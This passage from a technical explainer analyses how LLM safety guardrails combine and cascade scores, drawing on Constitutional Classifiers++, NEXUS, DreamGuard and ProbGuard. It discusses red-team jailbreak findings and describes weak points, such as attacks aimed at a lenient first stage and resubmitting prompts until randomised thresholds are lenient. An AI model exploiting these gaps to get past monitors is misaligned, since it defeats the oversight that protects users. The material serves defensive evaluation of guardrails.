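The table shows the results of applying six rules to three pairs of scores, assuming that both scores are calibrated probabilities and that 1% of traffic is unsafe. Here p_i is a score, z_i its logit, b the logit of the base rate and n the number of signals.

| Rule | Combined score | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.999 and 0.30 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
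| Maximum | largest p_i | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum (equal weights) | w_1·p_1 + … + w_n·p_n | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Mean of logits | sigmoid((z_1 + … + z_n) / n) | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p_1) × … × (1 − p_n) | 0.84 | 0.9993 | 0.02 |
| Sum of log-likelihood ratios | sigmoid(b + (z_1 − b) + … + (z_n − b)) | 0.996 | 0.99998 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | sigmoid(c + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n) | depends on the fit | depends on the fit | depends on the fit |

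Taking the maximum score assumes that one strong signal is enough, so a single faulty scorer can trigger the guardrail, as with category scores. It also ignores agreement between signals, so two scores of 0.60 give the same result as one.

**Weighted sum.** A weighted sum assumes that a given rise in one score always means the same change in risk, whatever the other scores are. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to combine a classifier's probability, a score for similarity to known prompts, and a general language model's score for whether the prompt implies harmful intent. The developer has to choose the weights. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) takes the plain mean of four language models' scores from 0 to 10, to reduce the influence of any one model's mistakes. But if only one model detects a disguised request and scores it 9, while the others score it 1, the mean is only 3.

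Averaging also does little to reduce errors that the models share. If the four models' errors are equally large, the mean has half the typical error of a single model when the errors are independent, but 84% of it when they have a correlation of 0.6.

**Mean of logits.** Averaging logits gives a very confident score more influence than averaging probabilities does. In the table, 0.999 and 0.30 average to 0.65 as probabilities but to 0.95 as logits, because moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes much more evidence than moving from 0.50 to 0.51. This method assumes that both scorers' confidence is justified. If one is overconfident and its logits run from −15 to 15 while the other's run from −3 to 3, the first will nearly always decide the result.

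**Noisy-or** treats each score as the probability of a separate harm, any one of which would make the item unsafe, and computes the probability that at least one is present, assuming that they occur independently. That makes sense for unrelated harms, but categories overlap. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection of nine datasets, re-annotated by people, in which 35.17% of unsafe examples violated several categories. If one threatening sentence scores 0.50 for both violence and harassment, noisy-or returns 0.75, although both scores come from the same evidence. Small scores also accumulate, so 50 detectors that each return 0.01 produce a combined score of 0.39.

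**Sum of log-likelihood ratios.** Adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is the same as multiplying the ratios, as in the pattern example. The two scores of 0.60 combine to 0.996 because, at a base rate of 1%, each has a likelihood ratio of about 149. This probability is correct if the scorers are independent given the label, but much too high if they make the same mistakes.

For the same calibrated scorers, however, this sum ranks items in the same order as the mean of logits. An operator who sets each rule's threshold to flag 0.1% of safe traffic would therefore make the same decisions with either rule. Overlap between the scorers still limits how well the combination works, but the inflated probability matters only if it is used as a probability, for example to weigh it against the consequences of a wrong decision.

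**Logistic regression.** The rules above assume how much the signals overlap, while logistic regression can partly learn the overlap from labelled examples. The inputs x_i can be logits, pattern matches or other features. If a classifier only repeats a pattern, their fitted weights will add up to about the weight that one of them would get alone. A reversed signal gets a negative weight, which is a mistake if the reversal comes from an oddity of the dataset, such as the famous names.

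Logistic regression needs examples with every signal recorded, and the developer may have to refit it when one of the scorers changes. In its basic form, a signal also adds the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the other signals' values. This doesn't fit the "lethal trifecta" that the software developer Simon Willison describes, in which an agent exposes its user to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally. An agent with only two of these lacks a condition for the theft, but an additive score would still rise with each, and an unrelated signal could push it over the threshold. To prevent this, the developer can add an input that equals 1 only when all three conditions are present.

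### Why a probe and a classifier work well together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers tested pairs of scorers by taking a weighted mean of their logits. They used the same jailbreak exchanges as in the comparison of single probes, with every system again refusing 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The best pair combined the probe with an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers call small. This pair let through substantially fewer attacks than either scorer alone. Pairing the Haiku-based classifier with an external one about a third its size brought only a modest improvement.

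The researchers attribute the difference to how similarly the scorers rank attacks. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than that between the two external classifiers, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. The lower correlation is plausible because the probe uses the guarded model's activations, while the external classifiers process the text themselves.

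The probe may also have been the better partner partly because it was more accurate, since it stopped more attacks on its own than the smaller external classifier did. To separate the effect of accuracy from that of independence, researchers would have to compare partners that are equally accurate but correlate differently with the Haiku-based classifier.

The correlations also cover only jailbreak attempts, but agreement on harmless traffic matters too. If two scorers give high scores to the same harmless conversations, averaging does little to lower those scores, so the threshold has to stay high to keep refusals at 0.1%.

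For each pair, the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test set, so every pair looks somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the winning pair, because equal weights worked almost as well. The production system gives the probe's logit a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's logit a weight of 0.45.

### When a signal is missing

A combination rule also has to work when a scorer times out, cannot read an image or never runs. Replacing the missing score with 0 treats the failure as evidence of safety. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and all three scores would be 0.80. If the first scorer fails and the software enters 0, the weighted sum drops from 0.80 to 0.40. Dividing by the sum of the remaining weights, 0.5, restores it to 0.80.

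With likelihood ratios, the operator can leave out a missing signal, which is the same as giving it a ratio of 1. This differs from a detector that ran and found nothing, which had a ratio of 0.70 in the example. With logistic regression, the developer can fit a separate model for each common combination of available signals. Each model needs its own threshold, because scores based on fewer signals will be distributed differently over safe traffic.

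Leaving out a missing signal is reasonable only if its absence is unrelated to risk. If a classifier times out mostly on very long prompts, and those prompts are more likely to be attacks, a timeout is evidence of an attack. The operator can then estimate a likelihood ratio for timeouts or send the affected prompts to another check.

The Model Context Protocol standard instead treats a tool without flags by default as able to modify data, potentially destructive, unsafe to call twice and in contact with the outside world. This protects users from tools that nobody has described, but many servers don't provide flags, so a strict client would often ask for confirmation. Clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

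Anthropic's production system is designed to run the external classifier only when the probe's score exceeds a threshold, so the classifier's score is usually missing and the decision is based on the probe alone. The classifier can therefore correct the probe's false alarms but can't catch attacks to which the probe gives a low score.

### Rules first, learned score second

Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, combine rules and a learned score in a monitor for agents. It reads the agent's plan, an ordered list of tool calls, before any of them runs. Nine fixed rules check for problems such as missing permissions and exceeded budgets, and an inspector searches the arguments of each call for credentials and sensitive file paths. A logistic regression turns nine features of the plan into a risk score, which the team adjusts by Platt scaling, a calibration method. The features are:

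- the number of steps, and the numbers of file, database and network steps;
- whether any step is irreversible, sensitive or deletes something;
- the total estimated cost and the number of different tool categories.

The monitor applies the following policy from top to bottom:

1. With two or more critical violations, it blocks the plan.
2. With one critical violation, it blocks the plan if the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user.
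3. With a high-severity violation, it asks the user.
4. With a medium-severity violation, it returns the plan for revision.
5. With no violation, it asks the user if the risk score is at least 0.70 and otherwise allows the plan.

The rules therefore do most of the detection. The risk score only determines whether to block or ask after a single critical violation, and serves as a backup when the rules find nothing.

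The team generated nearly all of its 428 synthetic plans from templates. On the test set, the risk score alone, with a threshold of 0.70, had an F1 of 54.9%, compared with 94.9% for the rules. It missed every plan that exceeded its budget, probably because it takes into account a plan's cost but not the remaining budget. Adding the score to the rules left F1 unchanged but raised the share of plans that received the right one of the four actions from 36.7% to 64.1%. The addition changed 35 decisions from asking the user to blocking, all correctly. A simpler policy of blocking after any critical violation would have made the same 35 corrections. The published ablation does not include that policy, so it is unclear how much the learned score adds to it.

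The comparison may also understate how well a learned detector could perform. Hossain and colleagues report an F1 of 94.9% for another logistic regression on the same nine features, so the high threshold may explain much of the poor result. With five more features from the argument inspector, logistic regression reached 97.0%.

The team reports that F1 is identical whether the thresholds for blocking and asking are 0.30 and 0.10 or 0.75 and 0.70, although one of their tables gives 95.3% and 94.9%, a difference of about one plan. Most of this stability follows from the policy. The blocking threshold cannot affect F1, because blocking and asking both count as flagging the plan. The asking threshold affects only plans without a violation, and almost none of those can have scored between 0.10 and 0.70, unless new catches and new false alarms cancelled out.

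The learned score therefore adds little as a backup on this test. The monitor missed six unsafe plans with the higher thresholds, and lowering the threshold for asking to 0.10 would have caught at most about one of them. F1 hardly changes with the thresholds, so it cannot show which thresholds would suit real traffic or whether the team tuned them on the test data, although the team takes the stable F1 as a sign that it did not.

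The share of correct actions changes with the thresholds, but the sample is too small to choose between them. The share was 66.7% with the higher pair and 65.1% with the lower, which fits 42 and 41 correct out of 63. The size of the test set is unclear. The team says it set aside 15% of the 428 plans for testing, or about 64, but also gives the test set as 128 plans. The stated training, validation and test sets add up to 491 plans, more than the 428 available. With 64 test plans, the margin of error around a share of two-thirds is about 12 percentage points either way, so a difference of one plan is meaningless.

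False alarms are even harder to measure with so few plans, because only about a fifth are safe. A test set of 64 would contain about 12 safe plans. The set of 128 had 25, and the monitor flagged one of them. That is a false positive rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. The counts published for this set also imply an F1 of 96.5%, not 94.9%.

The monitor did worse on plans that didn't come from its templates. The team wrote 200 plans without matching the vocabulary of the rules. The monitor intervened on 16 of the 35 safe plans and allowed 23 of the 165 unsafe ones. It never requested a revision, although that was the right action for 40 plans. On this set, GPT-4o had an F1 of 95.6% and took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS had an F1 of 88.1% and took 0.2 milliseconds.

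On AgentHarm, a public benchmark in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools, the monitor received only the tools, not the user's request. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks, and its precision of 50.8% implies that it also flagged about 68% of the harmless ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so a flag barely changes the probability that a task is harmful. The rules alone had the same F1, because a score computed from the same plan cannot recover an intention that appears only in the request.

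## Scoring in stages, cheap detector first

Running a compute-heavy scorer on every item wastes most of the computation, because most traffic is plainly harmless. A cascade runs a lightweight scorer on every item and a heavier one only when the first score is inconclusive. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for example, a guard with 0.8 billion parameters checks every request, a larger guard rechecks the borderline ones, and human reviewers take the cases that remain uncertain.

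### Two thresholds or one

A cascade with two thresholds works as follows:

1. The cheap scorer scores the item.
2. If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the item passes.
3. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the guardrail flags the item.
4. If the score lies in between, the costly scorer decides.

A one-threshold cascade has only a lower threshold. Every item that scores above it goes to the second scorer, which uses more compute, so the first scorer can never flag an item by itself.

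The table compares the two designs on 100,000 invented items, of which 100 are unsafe. At the lower threshold, the cheap scorer picks out 95 unsafe items and 9,990 safe ones. The costly scorer flags 80% of the unsafe items it receives and 1% of the safe ones. In the two-threshold version, 40 unsafe and 20 safe items score above the upper threshold.

| Design | Unsafe items flagged | Safe items flagged | Items the costly scorer reads |
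|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap scorer alone, lower threshold | 95 | 9,990 | 0 |
| One-threshold cascade | 76 | 100 | 10,085 |
| Two-threshold cascade | 84 | 120 | 10,025 |

In the one-threshold cascade, both scorers have to flag an unsafe item to stop it. Recall is therefore 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, and even a perfect second scorer could not raise it above the first scorer's 95%. The two-threshold cascade has the same limit, because items below the lower threshold also pass without a second reading. Its upper threshold stops eight unsafe items that the second scorer would have cleared, but it also stops 20 safe items that the first scorer wrongly flagged.

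The first stage can flag liberally because it escalates items instead of refusing them. A guardrail that refused 10% of safe requests would be unusable, but here only 100 of the 9,990 end in a refusal. The first stage can also check for something easier to detect than whether an item is unsafe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes OpenAI systems that first use a fast classifier to detect whether the content concerns biology at all.

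Some cascades have more than two stages. GuardChain, the pipeline in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), runs regular expressions first, then a small classifier on a CPU, then a model on a GPU. The first two stages can each block, allow or escalate. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) builds the stages into a single probe, which computes a linear score first and adds terms for interactions between activations only while the probability stays in an uncertain band around 0.5.

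Adding a weaker classifier as a first stage can even improve accuracy. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested one-threshold cascades on prompts about biological weapons. Some slightly outperformed the second-stage classifier alone, probably because the two classifiers make different mistakes. A lenient first stage clears many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones.

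That advantage may disappear against an attacker who targets the first stage, since a prompt that gets a low score there never reaches the stronger model. This would not show up in the test set, because the people who wrote its attacks were targeting other classifiers. A one-threshold cascade can also do worse than its own first stage if the threshold is too high, because it treats every prompt below the threshold as harmless and discards the differences between their scores.

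### What a cascade costs

If C₁ is the cost of the first stage per item, C₂ that of the second, and f the share of traffic that the first stage escalates, the average cost is:

C = C₁ + f × C₂

Anthropic's first cascade, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used two exchange classifiers, which read each response together with its prompt. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. With the second classifier's compute, C₂, set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so halving its compute would lower the average to 0.27, while halving the escalation rate would lower it only to 0.38.

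A probe is therefore appealing as the first stage. It uses close to zero compute, so the total is roughly the escalation rate. In Anthropic's final system, a probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier of the same kind as before, so the total compute is about 0.055. That is one-eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the reported saving.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern with a second stage as large as the guarded model. The best first stages were a probe with a moving average and a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained. Both cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The probe did best when the cascade had to cost less than 5% of running the large classifier on everything, although the team used illustrative costs because the real ones are confidential.

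A cascade also adds delay, but only for the items it escalates.

### Anthropic's two cascades

For its first cascade, Anthropic set the second stage's threshold so that this stage alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. It set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of the attacks the company had collected. In the final system, decisions on escalated exchanges depend on the combined score of the probe and the classifier.

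The table compares both with the single exchange classifier. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that works on more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| | Exchange classifier | Two-classifier cascade | Final system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic reaching the second stage | no second stage | about 10% | about 5.5% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 18.5% | 2.3% |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
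| Red-team queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0089 | 0.0088 | 0.0051 |

The two-classifier cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but much of that saving came from a newer model and a more efficient pipeline. With those changes, the second-stage classifier used three times less compute even when it ran alone on all traffic. The cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. The formula for a cascade's compute predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures may explain part of the difference. The final system's 40-fold saving includes the same pipeline improvements.

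The cascade's vulnerability rate matched the exchange classifier's. This does not prove that screening with a smaller model is harmless, because the second stage had improved at the same time and could have made up for attacks the first stage missed. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and given testers the old questions with their grading rubrics. Testers took 33 hours on average to find a vulnerability, less time than with the exchange classifier.

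No tester in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that made the two-classifier cascade answer all eight questions in the required detail. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that expert testers outside the program did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty program can miss jailbreaks that exist.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate of the systems compared, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the system were as vulnerable as the two-classifier cascade, we would expect 1.7 findings in 198,000 queries, and testers would find one or none almost half the time.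 Even at the older system's rate of 0.0187 per thousand queries, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat findings as independent and ignore the change of guarded model from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the first generation of its classifiers to 0.05% for the final system, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, whereas the 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged. It measured the 0.05% from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. When the researchers rebuilt the earlier design for their own comparison, it refused 0.073%, so the drop from that version is about a third. The final system also refuses more than the two-classifier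 cascade.

The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness or the drop in refusals. According to Anthropic, the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, while the first generation added 23.7%.

### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade from their rolling-mean probe for cyberattack prompts and a prompted Gemini model.

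One way to choose the thresholds is to escalate every item within a fixed distance of the probe's usual cut-off. But false alarms and missed attacks rarely cost the same, so the best band is usually lopsided. The team therefore searched for the two thresholds separately:

1. Start by sending every item to the language model.
2. Sort the items by probe score. Compute how much the error would change if the probe decided each one, with low scorers passing and high scorers flagged.
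3. Return items to the probe from the bottom and the top of the list, always choosing the end that adds the least error per language-model call saved.
4. Continue until the cascade reaches the desired cost or the lowest error.

Returning an item to the probe lowers error when the probe is right and the language model is wrong, so it can improve accuracy as well as save money. To meet an exact budget, an operator may have to switch at random between two pairs of thresholds. An attacker could then resubmit a prompt until the more lenient pair was applied. The setting with the lowest error avoids this problem because it never needs random switching.

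The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. Its error was lower than with the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have produced an error of 2.59%, so the benefit came from choosing the right prompts to send. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level.

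Deferring 8% of prompts to Flash is hard to reconcile with a cost of one-fiftieth, or 2%, of running Flash on every prompt. Flash would have to cost about a quarter as much on the average deferred prompt as on the average prompt overall. That is possible, because the test set included prompts of over 900,000 tokens and the probe may have settled most of them without Flash. But an appendix gives the share of deferred prompts as about 3%, which would fit the cost better.

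It is also uncertain whether the cascade is more accurate than Flash, though it is clearly far cheaper. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, and they account for different sources of uncertainty. The probe's interval covers how much its error might change if the team repeated its 100 training runs and picked the best again, while Flash's covers only the limited size of the test set. The cascade's interval combines both. The team also drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the best point look slightly better than it is.

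### When confidence is a poor guide

Both thresholds in Google's cascade apply to the probe's score, so the decision to escalate depends on how confident the probe is. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two fixed models. If a₁ and a₂ are the chances that the first and second models classify an item correctly, and c is the cost of running the second, the cascade should escalate when:

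a₂ − a₁ > c

This rule depends on how much the second model would help, while a confidence rule uses only a₁. The two rules agree if the second model is equally reliable on every item, because it then helps most where the first model is weakest. More generally, they agree whenever ranking items by a₁ gives the same order as ranking them by a₁ − a₂. The invented items below do not meet that condition.

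| Item | a₁ | a₂ | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security question on which expert annotators disagree | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Insult, when the second stage knows only weapons | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Threat in a language the first stage rarely saw in training | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A confidence rule escalates the security question first and the threat last, but escalation helps only with the threat. The best rule at c = 0.05 would escalate only the threat.

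The items correspond to the three failures that Jitkrittum and colleagues identify: noisy labels, a specialist second model, and distribution shift. Distribution shift can also distort the first stage's confidence. If that stage classifies a threat as harmless with 97% confidence, the threat passes without a second reading, even though the stage is right on such items only 75% of the time.

The team tested all three cases on image classification. In one experiment, the second model had trained on every dog picture but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. Deferring based on the first model's confidence sent the second model many pictures without dogs, which it classified poorly. A small network that used the first model's outputs to predict when the second would do better made better deferral decisions. But when the second model had trained on 8% of the other pictures, its strengths were harder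 to predict, and one such network overfitted its training data. The team did not test guardrails, so the size of the effect on harmful text is unknown.

In a cascade, the larger model can correct the small classifier's mistakes only if the small one is unsure when it makes them, so it isn't enough for the two to make different mistakes. On one dataset in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, only 23% of the errors of a small classifier and a larger model overlapped, which the paper takes as a reason to chain them. The band of scores that get escalated also has to suit the classifier's cut-off. If a classifier works best with a cut-off of 0.15, a band from 0.35 to 0.65 leaves the close calls to that classifier and escalates items well above the cut-off. The paper recommends tuning the band for each task in such cases.

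### Scores from different stages

The scores a cascade records come from different scorers and do not share a scale. In Google's system, the prompted model returns only a verdict, so prompts deferred to it have no final score. In Anthropic's system, the final score for most exchanges is the probe's logit. For the rest, it is a weighted mixture of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

Suppose such a system escalates exchanges with a probe logit above 0. Exchange A has a logit of −0.1, so it isn't escalated and keeps that as its final score. Exchange B has a logit of 0.1, and the classifier gives it −4, so its final score is 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × (−4), or about −1.7. B now looks much safer than A, although the probe found it slightly more suspicious. The classifier might have scored A just as low, but a review team that ranked exchanges by final score would put A first only because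 the classifier never scored it. To avoid this, the operator can record both scores and the stage that made the decision, and rank the two groups separately.

The items that reach the second stage also differ from ordinary traffic. In the worked example at the start of this section, 0.1% of all items are unsafe, compared with 0.9% of escalated items, and the safe items that get escalated tend to resemble attacks. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic do not apply to escalated items, so the operator has to test the second stage on those.

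Misses at the first stage are harder to measure. In the same example, five unsafe items are among the 89,915 that pass without a second reading. If the operator sent a random 1,000 of those to the second-stage scorer, the sample would include at least one of the five only about once in 18 tries. Running known attacks through the whole cascade is a more practical way to measure what the first stage misses, though it can't show how that stage would handle an attack nobody has tried yet.

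## Scores over a conversation or an agent's run

An agent's run is the series of steps it takes to complete a task. A guardrail that scores each step separately can miss harm that comes from the run as a whole. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document.

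A conversation can be unsafe even if no single turn (a user message and the reply) scores above the threshold. Mishra and colleagues call this conversational risk accumulation. A user might split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions, wear down the model's refusals, or collect small facts about a person until they can identify that person.

### Ways to use the history

The most direct remedy is to rescore the whole transcript after every step, so that the scorer can connect the file with the link. But in a 200-step run with steps of equal length, the scorer would have to read 20,100 steps' worth of text instead of 200, unless it can reuse its earlier computations.

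The alternatives combine the scores of individual steps. An operator can take the highest score so far, keep a running score that decays, or treat the steps as separate harms and combine their scores by noisy-or. The table shows all three methods applied to invented runs. At each step, the running score in the table is 80% of its previous value plus the new score, so it can exceed 1.

| Run | Maximum | Peak running score | Noisy-or |
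|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, the third scoring 0.90 and the rest 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Six steps, each scoring 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| 200 steps, each scoring 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The maximum does not reflect the steadily suspicious scores in the second run. Noisy-or does, but it gives almost the same score to the long harmless run, because its score can never fall. The running score separates the second run from the third, but only 11% of a score's contribution remains after ten steps, so this method can miss harm spread thinly over a long run.

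None of these rules can add evidence that is missing from the step scores. If the three file actions score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, they look like ordinary office work however the operator combines the scores. The scorer has to take the earlier steps into account when it scores the later ones.

### False alarms per run

False alarms accumulate over steps, as they do over categories and tokens. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 200-step run is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The chance is 2% for 20 steps and 63% for 1,000. To keep it at 1% for 200-step runs, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.005% per step, or one false alarm in 20,000 harmless steps.

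Errors within a run are rarely independent, since the steps share a task, a user and often the same files. Depending on how much they overlap, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step could mean false alarms in anywhere from 0.1% to 20% of harmless 200-step runs. The operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole runs.

### Setting the threshold on whole runs

DreamGuard sets its threshold this way. It works as follows:

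1. Before each action, a language model with fixed weights converts the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small recurrent network adds them to a fixed-size summary of the run and predicts how the summary would look after the action.
2. From that prediction, the guard computes an immediate-hazard score, for whether this action would itself cause harm, and a second score for whether the run is approaching a hazard. In training, the target for the second score was 1 at the hazard and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 earlier than that.
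3. The guard accumulates the second score in two ways, as a moving average over the run and as a mean of the last few steps.
4. A weighted noisy-or fuses the immediate-hazard score with these two averages.
5. The developers run the guard on a set of safe calibration runs and record the maximum fused score in each.
6. They sort these maxima and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of safe runs should reach it.

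With n safe runs and a permitted share α, the threshold is the kth smallest of the runs' highest scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. For 99 runs and a target of 5%, k is 95. A new safe run has about a 5% chance of reaching the threshold, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration runs. Because each run contributes only its highest score, the calculation already reflects how many steps the runs have and how their errors overlap. A 1% target needs at least 99 safe runs. With fewer, the threshold is set to the highest score in any of the runs, which cannot guarantee 1%.

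The guard holds an action when the fused score reaches this threshold. It blocks an action outright when the immediate-hazard score reaches a second threshold, which the developers set in the same way but with a stricter limit on false alarms.

Lin and colleagues trained and calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. They then applied it with the same thresholds to three benchmarks of mainly immediate hazards, such as prompt injection.

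| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | F1 | Best F1 of six other guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 96.4% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 74.9% | 80.0% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 82.1% | 70.4% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The guard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. On the other benchmarks, its detection holds up better than its false positive rate, which is almost eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift. The published SafetyDrift percentages fit a test set of 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs, with one false alarm and one miss, so the true false positive rate on SafetyDrift could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 19%.

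On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.6 steps. Its training targets were 0 more than three steps before a hazard, so this is earlier than it was trained to intervene. The guard may have been responding to the kind of task that ends badly in this benchmark, rather than to risk building up during the run. The two closest rivals intervened early in 87.1% of runs. That figure fits 27 out of 31 runs, but 96.3% can't come from 31 runs, so the comparison may not use the same test set.

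In the run that Lin and colleagues use to illustrate accumulation, the fused score reaches 0.34 at the second step, drops to 0.007 just before the hazard, and jumps to 0.92 at the hazard, so it doesn't rise gradually either.

In tests on ASSE-Security, the guard relied mostly on the immediate-hazard score to detect unsafe runs. With that score removed, it caught only 37.5% of them. Without the score for approaching hazards, it caught slightly more than the full version (83.4%) but flagged 24.9% of safe runs. Without the recurrent memory, it caught every unsafe run but flagged 73.7% of safe ones.

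The team also tested the guard live, with GPT-5.1 as the agent, simulated tools and at most six steps per case. The share of 48 unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 19% without a guardrail to 73% with DreamGuard, while the share of 52 harmless tasks that succeeded fell from 94% to 90%. With TS-Guard, the next-best guardrail, the same share of harmless tasks succeeded, but three fewer unsafe cases ended safely. The team set α to 0.6 for this test, which nominally permits false alarms in 60% of safe runs. Only two fewer harmless tasks succeeded with DreamGuard than without a guardrail, so either far fewer than 60% of harmless runs reached the threshold or a hold rarely made the task fail.

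### Forecasting where a response is heading

DreamGuard's second score forecasts whether a response will become harmful, which is different from scoring what the model has already written. Suppose a response has so far only introduced a chemical. A scorer that judges the existing text might correctly return 0.02. But if the model would go on to give dangerous instructions in six out of ten continuations, the correct forecast is 0.60. A guardrail that stops the response at this point acts before any harm appears, but four out of ten such responses would have stayed harmless.

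*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to make such forecasts from the first few tokens of a response. The written tokens show only part of what the guarded model was likely to do. For instance, a model that begins with a refusal may have given a 40% probability to a first word that leads to compliance. The guard takes the 50 most likely tokens at each position, converts each into the vector that its own language model uses for that token, and averages the vectors, weighted by probability. It reads the resulting sequence together with the user's prompt. The guard needs the model's output probabilities but, unlike a probe, not its activations, so one guard can serve several models.

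The team had the guarded model continue each opening 16 times, for up to 512 tokens, and a judge model labelled every continuation. The training target was the share labelled unsafe, so four unsafe continuations out of 16 gave a target of 0.25. With 128 continuations instead of 16, 3.6% of openings would have crossed the line between safe and unsafe.

After ten tokens, ProbGuard's forecasts were close to these targets. Huang and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and target after sorting the forecasts into ten bins. The error averaged 3.7% across three guarded models and three sets of prompts, and ranged from 0.7% to 9.9%. The best existing guard on average, a streaming version of Qwen3Guard, had an error of 13.1%. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and target, was 0.029 for ProbGuard and 0.142 for Qwen3Guard.

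Most of this improvement probably comes from training on forecasts rather than from reading the output probabilities. On one set of prompts, with Qwen3-8B as the guarded model, a version trained on the written tokens alone had a Brier score of 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the full version and 0.115 for the streaming Qwen3Guard. The output probabilities helped more with a Llama model, where they lowered the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.8%.

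The calibration is also measured against the team's judge, which matched the dataset's own labels on 94.3% of responses and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. An opening that never leads to harm could therefore have an average target of about 0.06, and a forecast of that value would count as perfectly calibrated.

To test early stopping, the team ran six kinds of jailbreak against Qwen3-8B, using 100 harmful prompts from each of two collections. Each guard made its decision after ten tokens.

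| Guardrail | Successful attacks, AdvBench prompts | Successful attacks, HarmBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 2.8% |

No kind of jailbreak succeeded more than 1% of the time against the larger ProbGuard. But a guardrail that stopped every response would have scored 0%, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often theirs stops responses to harmless prompts. The 3,000 training examples they chose were also all harmful.

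Testing on harmless prompts matters because the forecast may depend heavily on the prompt and the first words of the reply. ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.017 after five tokens and improved only to 0.016 after 20. When every test prompt is harmful, a guard can do well by detecting whether the model has started to refuse. That shortcut would fail on a nurse's question about overdose limits, where a helpful opening doesn't indicate danger.

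### Hand-built signals for a conversation

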